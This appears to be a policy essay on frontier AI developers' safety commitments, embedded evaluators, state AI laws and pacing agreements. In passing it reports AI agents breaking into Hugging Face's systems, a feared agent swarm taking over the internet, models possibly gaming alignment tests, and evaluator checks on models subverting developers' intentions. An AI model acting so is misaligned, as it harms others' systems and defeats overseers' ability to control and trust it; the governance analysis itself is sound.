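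Employees have influenced a company at least once. In 2018, after staff protested against Google's work on a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, Google then took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021 that seemed to conflict with the pledge, dismissed employees who protested, and formally dropped the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and the geopolitical situation. Staff opinion apparently secured the pledge but was not strong enough to preserve it. A careful recruit might therefore give little weight to a general statement of principle, even one that was sincere when it was made.

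Governments mainly punish visible failures. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A careful developer benefits from avoiding such incidents whether or not it signs anything. Signing would have to bring a further benefit, such as the lighter inspections that participants in the 33/50 programme seem to have received. There is not yet enough evidence to show whether regulators treat AI companies that sign commitments more leniently.

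### What each commitment would cost a careless developer

The commitments differ in how hard they would be for a careless developer to fake.

| Commitment | Cost to a careful developer | Extra cost to a careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General pledge | Very little | None, unless somebody later compares its conduct with the pledge |
| Published safety framework | Staff time to write it | None until a model reaches a threshold, when it must add safeguards, hold the model back or openly break its rule |
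| Outside audit of its own controls | Fees and staff time | Building the controls it lacks, unless it chose easy ones |
| Embedded evaluators who can publish | Staff time and the risk of leaked secrets | Exposure of whatever the evaluators find and the company cannot redact |

A general pledge is clearly not a reliable signal of quality. A published framework is a better one because it limits what the company can do later, but only if the company cannot quietly rewrite it before a model reaches the threshold. Thresholds place no burden on a company while its models are far from them. They become a useful signal when models get close, because a careless developer then has something to lose.

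An audit could be a better signal of a developer's quality, unless the law already requires one. Illinois requires safety audits, so an audit done only to comply with that law does not signal quality.

In the earlier worked example, a penalty of 4 kept careless firms from faking compliance if the chance of exposure was above one in two, and a penalty of 19 lowered that threshold to one in five. But evaluators also sometimes wrongly condemn careful firms. If a wrongly condemned firm suffers the same penalty and fall in price as an exposed careless firm, a careful firm will sign only if the chance of this mistake is below 40% with the smaller penalty, or 16% with the larger one.

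If evaluators often misjudge firms, heavy penalties deter careful ones from making safety commitments. If evaluators were equally likely to condemn careful and careless firms, no penalty would separate the two.

AI evaluators may not be able to tell the two apart reliably. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for much of the current talk of auditing and verifying. Companies seldom make claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report how models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. This objection is weaker for simpler matters. An evaluator can check whether a company ran the tests it said it would, even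 if nobody is sure what a good result means.

### The pledges to admit evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models during and after training. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September.

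A firm that wanted to stand out would act first and alone. But if standing out were its only aim, it would be unlikely to ask its competitors to do the same, and OpenAI's promise removed the distinction almost at once. Since then the two companies have differed mainly in the terms they offered.

Negotiating those terms took weeks. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's conditions was time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is common for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers, but it also gives a company some control over when bad news appears. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it emerged in October that both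 companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what they cover.

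Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews risks from biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval first. If a company can block a report, outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator who has published nothing found a problem, found none or has not finished, so this arrangement is a much weaker signal. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them.

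### The first findings

METR published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The evaluators also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that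 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", though Anthropic's public wording was arguably accurate. Embedded evaluators can find this kind of problem because they can compare public statements with private documents that outsiders cannot see.

Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing this conclusion, so the arrangement met the theory's requirement that a signal be costly. However, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

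If that is right, what a company stands to lose by admitting evaluators depends partly on how far ahead it is. However careful it is, a leading developer has more secrets to protect than one that is behind. Refusing to admit evaluators is then poor evidence of carelessness, because a careful company with a valuable lead might also refuse.

The public reaction may also discourage imitation. METR's report raised concern about how close AI companies were to building systems that improve themselves, and some people called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even if those calls were justified, careful companies will have less reason to admit evaluators if people react more strongly to bad news from a company that admits them than to silence from one that does not.

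### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it would admit staff from four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes this as a pilot. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but would also publish some findings.

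The terms for Apollo Research are the best documented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They would assess, among other things, whether training had encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice if a model reasoned about doing so. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

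Critics focused on access to staff. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees often know what the documents leave out, so restricting these conversations lowers the chance of exposure. In the worked example, the risk of exposure is what keeps a careless firm from signing.

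OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but the arrangement doesn't meet the September pledge. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

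Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators, but he thought it fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to the Accord without mentioning that promise. The Accord requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI may well have met it. A company that has made both a demanding promise and an easier one can choose which to measure itself against, so outsiders have to keep track of both.

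The difference in terms is modest evidence that Anthropic was willing to expose more of its work to at least one outside organisation. It does not prove that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, because OpenAI admitted four organisations with different specialisms, and Anthropic also withheld some information and gave SecureBio fewer rights.

Both companies chose their own evaluators, which Gyges considers a serious weakness in METR's case. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the task and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Revocable access is less damaging to a signal than to a regulator. METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but outsiders would learn something if Anthropic expelled it after an awkward finding.

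The contracts due from the Accord's other signatories by the end of 2026 offer a similar test. Hiring an auditor will not set any company apart if all six do it. Outsiders could learn more by comparing whether the contracts let each auditor speak to staff in private, publish without permission and describe what the company withheld.

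## AI safety commitments and the costs of competitors

A developer may profit from a law that requires audits if its competitors find them harder to afford. Critics say the leading AI developers are counting on this. They accuse the developers of adopting safety practices and then pressing for laws modelled on them, which burden smaller firms and publishers of open-weight models more. (An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, modify and run it.)

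### The charge and the replies

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of this criticism in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

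David Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). His complaint is closer to raising rivals' costs than to regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it.

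Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb and a startup cannot, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does. The column names Meta as the most exposed competitor because of its open models. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying in 2018 that a company like his "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle.

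Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense. This second argument is weaker, because Anthropic could want more startups that build products on its models and fewer that compete with it by training their own.

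Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and Amodei answered that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn thinks large companies probably do comply more easily, as restaurant chains do with food safety rules. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he argues the public is better off with the rules.

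Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the AI companies' views on safety are genuinely held. But he also says that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" against cheaper models. This gives the two companies a reason to want protection from competitors, though it does not show that they have sought it.

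AI companies are also accused of the opposite, trying to avoid regulation. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI safety law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president had failed to act because many were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. Companies lobby for both weak and strict rules, so the fact that a company lobbies is little evidence of which it wants.

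### From safety frameworks to state laws

Developers had already written safety frameworks when legislators began to require them. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that lawmakers could pass a bill only by working with the industry's existing approach. The laws therefore gave voluntary frameworks legal weight but left most of their content to the companies.

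California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic influenced revisions to the bill and then said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Amodei later told KQED that the bill's precise tests would have been too rigid for a fast-moving field.

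Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, as Axios reported in *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

| Law | Main requirement | Who bears it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025, later revised) | Similar to SB 53 | Same |
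| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Similar, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 | Same |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Meet standards for assessing and auditing AI | Organisations that assess or audit AI |

New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement originally, but it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then adopted one, by votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states have essentially created a national framework.

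The two newer California laws mostly concern auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. OpenAI endorsed both. The laws could help or hurt its competitors. If few auditors qualify, audits will be expensive, and developers that already have an auditor will have an advantage. But common standards spare each developer from negotiating its own, which helps those with the least experience.

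### The European code

The European Union instead passed a law first, then added a voluntary code to help companies follow it. Its AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published the month before, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

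Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, though Google warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and rejected the rest. This suggests that the leading developers did not want the code in order to burden their rivals with safety rules, since the rivals would then probably have objected mainly to those rules. Publishers of open-weight models also disagreed among themselves, since Mistral signed and Meta did not. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way, so the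 code itself adds little to its costs.

### Fixed costs and fines

Townhall is right that most of the cost of these laws is fixed. A company writes one safety framework, and an auditor checks one set of procedures, whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Published estimates of the cost are scarce and mostly concern other rules. In 2021 a study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The higher set-up figure is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €500 million a year, but about 17% for one that takes in €2 million. Such costs could keep small firms out of a market if the law applied to them.

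Close outside scrutiny of a frontier developer can cost far more. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that makes the same charge as Sacks, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, which is 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion in August 2026 but would be 40% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year.

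No state requires anything on this scale. The Illinois audit only checks whether a company has followed its own framework, which should cost much less. But the Accenture contract shows that the details would matter a great deal if a law ever required evaluators to work inside every developer.

Caps on fines limit how much the current laws can burden a company. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and Latham & Watkins report that Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If compliance cost more than the fines, a company might break the law and pay them, though it would also risk bad publicity and repeated fines.

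### Who is exempt

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei's description of SB 53 as exempting smaller companies is slightly overstated, because a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has some duties, though few small companies can afford to train one.

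These thresholds are the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic is trying to keep newcomers out. Nearly all the startups that Sacks wanted to protect fall below them, while Anthropic and OpenAI are far above. Anthropic also says it asked for smaller companies to be exempt, whereas a company trying to keep newcomers out should have wanted a low threshold or none.

A threshold can still discourage a firm from growing past it, but this would matter mainly in an industry of slow-growing firms. Suppose the audit and the extra staff cost $5 million a year, and a firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit. A firm that crosses the threshold then needs another $50 million of revenue to be as profitable as before, so it might prefer to stay just below. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, and a firm growing at that pace would go from $500 million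 to $550 million in about two weeks.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, acknowledges that developers lose control of the weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. A law requiring developers to monitor how people use their models, or to withdraw a dangerous one, would therefore be expensive for closed developers to follow and impossible for open-weight ones. A revenue threshold solves this problem only for small open-weight developers. The state laws mostly avoid it by letting each company write its own framework, but a stricter law might not.

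### Do the sponsors comply more cheaply?

Anthropic had published a framework two years before SB 53 became law, so the law required little new work. But this gave it hardly any advantage over its main competitors, because most of them had published their own by February 2025. In Denicolò's numerical example, the early adopter gained from regulation only if its cost advantage over its competitor exceeded its own cost of complying. A law that costs all the large developers very little is unlikely to give any of them an advantage worth lobbying for.

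Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. This document was much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. A company that wanted to make compliance expensive for competitors would have had some reason to file its most detailed rules and urge the state to expect the same from others. Anthropic's lawyers may simply have wanted to limit its legal risk, but the framework showed competitors how little they could file.

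Audits may create a larger difference. Anthropic and OpenAI were working with outside evaluators by November 2026, so they will have experience with them before the Illinois requirement begins. However, both companies brought in those evaluators after Illinois had passed its law, so they cannot have done it to persuade Illinois that audits were feasible, though they may have hoped to persuade Congress.

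Competitors could also object to particular evaluators. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which David Sacks said that METR was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff, and that the leading companies did not need the same evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. If a law made Meta admit an evaluator it believed was close to Anthropic, Meta would have to worry about its secrets as well as the fees. A law could avoid this by letting each company choose from several approved evaluators, but companies might then choose the most lenient one.

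A firm that wants to burden competitors should keep its methods of cheap compliance to itself, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt. He also describes a way to spread costly practices without a law. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in it. This pressures competitors to spend more on safety, but they can relieve the pressure by copying the practice, and the published techniques make copying cheaper.

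### Would prices rise?

Fixed costs such as audit fees raise prices only if they drive competitors out of the market or keep new ones from entering. The exemptions in current laws make both unlikely.

Even if a stricter law raised competitors' marginal costs, it would help the leading companies only if customers could not switch to products the law did not cover. In the earlier example of a dominant firm with 60% of the market, a rule that added 10 cents to the small firms' marginal cost raised the price by about 6 cents. If the rule covered only a quarter of the small firms' output, the price would rise by about 1.5 cents.

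State governments have little practical power over many of the cheapest alternatives in AI. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models. Many of these open-weight models come from China, and Illinois could hardly enforce an annual audit on a Chinese company whose model is already on thousands of computers.

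A developer trying to protect its prices would therefore care more about restricting Chinese models than about SB 53, and critics have more evidence on this point. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about the risks of strong Chinese open models. Amodei has argued against selling advanced American chips to China, and OpenAI reportedly supports a bill to restrict such sales. A chip shortage raises the cost of every answer a Chinese company's model gives, which no safety framework does. But chip controls did not begin as a code of conduct, and people with no stake in either company support them on national security grounds. Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

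The companies' positions on open-weight models in general are less clear. Microsoft's letter urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the 25 original signatories in July 2026, and argued that they would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google had signed by 3 August, but Anthropic had not. Signing a letter is easy, but a company lobbying for a crackdown would have had good reason not to. Amodei has said he favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks, which could mean anything from a light duty to a heavy one.

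### What the companies lobbied for

A company that wants a law to burden its competitors can be expected to keep asking for one while its advantage lasts, but OpenAI's position changed repeatedly. Axios (2025) reported in March that the leading companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to expressing confidence about growth and competition with China. In August, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI tried to pressure SB 53's supporters with legal threats. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when Newsom signed the law, an OpenAI spokesperson gave it a qualified welcome as a step towards a federal standard.

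A year later OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said it "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This overstates its support for SB 53 before the law passed. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the newer California bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. The change also came two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when several safety bills were taking shape in Congress. OpenAI's behaviour is therefore also consistent with expecting a law and wanting to influence it.

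The rules OpenAI proposed would not be especially hard on competitors. Lehane wanted them to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and not to startups or to researchers far from the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for such a law and found that its central requirement was a federal evaluation before release. This would be a small burden on all companies, because the evaluator could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead.

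People who have worked with legislators more commonly complain that companies weaken rules. Miller (2024) reports in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who helped draft several California bills, said AI executives' calls for regulation deserve scepticism because the industry works behind the scenes to water down or kill bills it dislikes. The loss of New York's audit requirement fits his account.

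The lobbying over SB 315 in Illinois fits the rivals'-costs explanation better. The NYU Stern centre reports that a fierce technology lobby opposed the bill, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. This split would make sense if the two companies thought they could comply more cheaply than others, but also if they had concluded that audits were necessary, or if they preferred SB 315 to a stricter federal law they thought was coming.

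Critics and defenders also disagree about whether companies should help write the rules. In Chalfant's *Debatable* (2026), Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, says AI companies should be regulated but should not write the regulations. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security replies that governments know too little about AI to regulate it well without the industry. If he is right, a law will resemble the leading companies' practices whether or not those companies want to burden competitors, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they do.

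### Newcomers and equals

A law can harm newcomers without giving any large company an advantage over the others. Most of the evidence so far concerns newcomers, and little of it shows that the law harms them. Most newcomers are exempt, and for the few that would cross the threshold, the cost of complying is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

There is much less evidence on whether Anthropic or OpenAI has gained an advantage over companies of similar size. SB 53 took effect only at the beginning of 2026, and the Illinois audits start in 2028, so it is too early to look for an effect on market shares. In any case, the fixed-cost argument does not apply to large rivals. By Townhall's own figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025. Meta could pay for the Accenture contract with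 0.3% of its annual profit. If strict rules would hurt Meta more than Anthropic, it is because Meta publishes open models.

This could become important because Amodei has since asked for much stricter rules. In a November 2026 essay, he proposed five principles for federal law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in full. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training and using new models, undergo outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access. Authorities could block the training or release of models that did not meet safety standards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

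The principles address one of the critics' suspicions. Townhall had complained that Amodei did not mention product liability in his September essay, and Sacks had accused the companies of wanting to replace it with a regulatory approval process. Under the November proposal, companies would remain liable for harm they carelessly caused, even if they had followed the AI rules. States could also set stricter rules in many areas.

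The waiting period would set back the leading company most. If it were four months ahead of competitors that did not have to wait, a delay of 60 to 90 days could use up half to three-quarters of its lead. No company would propose this to raise its rivals' costs. But if "near the frontier" included models four months behind it, publishers of the best open-weight models would also have to wait, and would need to satisfy an authority that knew they could never withdraw what they released.

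Where Congress draws that line may matter more to competition than anything in the existing state laws. Congress is more likely to act once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), although the White House may resist. Anthropic and OpenAI will then have to say which competitors a bill should cover. If they lobby to include open models that are well behind their own and pose no comparable danger, Sacks's charge will be much more convincing.

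## AI safety commitments as limits accepted together

Frontier developers often say they would take more care if their competitors did too. The two-firm game shows why they might mean it, but a careless firm could say the same thing as an excuse.

### From a race to the top to a shared pace

For years Anthropic hoped that no agreement would be necessary. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that a safety practice is affordable, and pressure from recruits, customers and the media leads others to copy it. Amodei accepts that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that Anthropic being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

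By September 2026, Amodei thought leading by example was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he urged developers to improve model capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to accelerate AI research, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a swarm of agents could pursue goals nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

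His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists what companies might agree to limit: computing power, the kinds of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer continued.

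Amodei expected coordination to allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI made a similar argument in an essay on 30 November. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company said it often made safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and that shared standards would protect cautious developers from a competitive disadvantage.

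Employees had already raised the issue in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. MLex reported in *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. The signatories did not promise to slow down, so the companies gave up little by endorsing the letter.

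Meta's Mark Zuckerberg dissented from the September proposal. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If every developer would delay models when necessary, a shared limit would add nothing. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities out of their products (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Amodei, however, wanted to limit development itself.

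Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Whether a limit would protect its lead depends on how the limit works. The ranking stays the same if every company has to progress at the same reduced rate, but if every company has to stop at the same level of capability until it can show adequate safeguards, the leader stops first and the others catch up. A leader that wanted only to protect its position should therefore prefer a limit on rates. Amodei called for limits on the rate of progress in September, but the waiting period he proposed in November would disadvantage the leader most. OpenAI proposed capability thresholds in November.

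### Release clauses in safety frameworks

Developers had applied the same reasoning in their safety frameworks well before 2026, by including clauses that release them from commitments in response to a competitor's actions. The clauses differ in what a competitor must do to trigger them.

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This is close to what one would expect from a firm that wants a shared limit, because a competitor's carelessness would only partly release OpenAI from its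 requirements, and OpenAI would have to disclose the change.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Google's adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google could therefore relax its safeguards even if no competitor had released anything dangerous. The wording does not specify how many organisations must adopt similar protocols, so Google might be able to relax its safeguards if just one did not.

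Anthropic's original 2023 policy contained a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The pledge had exceptions, though people often describe it as unconditional. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

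Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On that description, Anthropic would not have to pause if a competitor were a few weeks behind, whether that competitor was careful or reckless. In the two-firm game, a signatory has reason to relax only if the other firm is careless, so the new policy is a less convincing example of a shared limit than OpenAI's clause. It does describe a race accurately, though, and is perhaps more honest than a pledge the company no longer expected to keep.

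In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". One unwilling developer could prevent the slowdown, but a company that sincerely wanted a shared limit might make the same offer.

The frameworks may also have focused on the wrong stage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that they had dealt mainly with deploying finished models, but that danger now also arises during development. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to improve a model's capabilities meaningfully. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)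 A clause that depends on a competitor's release does not cover the competitor's training, which outsiders seldom see.

### Which practices have spread

If safety practices spread quickly by imitation, developers have less need for an agreement. Safety frameworks are the best test of whether they do, because they have been around longest.

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a first version three months later, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required either of them to, but the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so even the early adopters were not simply copying Anthropic. Most of the others published frameworks only after promising governments in Seoul that they would, and several did so around the deadline nine months later. Laws in California and elsewhere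 then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Imitation probably explains some of the early similarity, but government requests explain the later timing better, because a firm copying a useful idea has no reason to wait for a deadline.

The promise to admit embedded evaluators spread much faster, from Anthropic to OpenAI within a day. But OpenAI announced its evaluators only two months later, and on narrower terms. Four more companies accepted outside auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord, so it is again hard to tell how much was imitation and how much was a government's influence.

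Release clauses also spread. Within about six months of Anthropic's October 2024 footnote, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both published their own, without any government asking for them. The developers all faced the same competition and may have reached the idea independently, but the timing suggests that firms can copy each other's exceptions as readily as they copy precautions.

Amodei's best evidence for a race to the top is that competitors take an interest in a practice once recruits say they chose Anthropic for it. Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competitors may overestimate how much recruits care, because people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever they think it values. If so, competitors would lose interest once they discovered that the practice did not help them hire.

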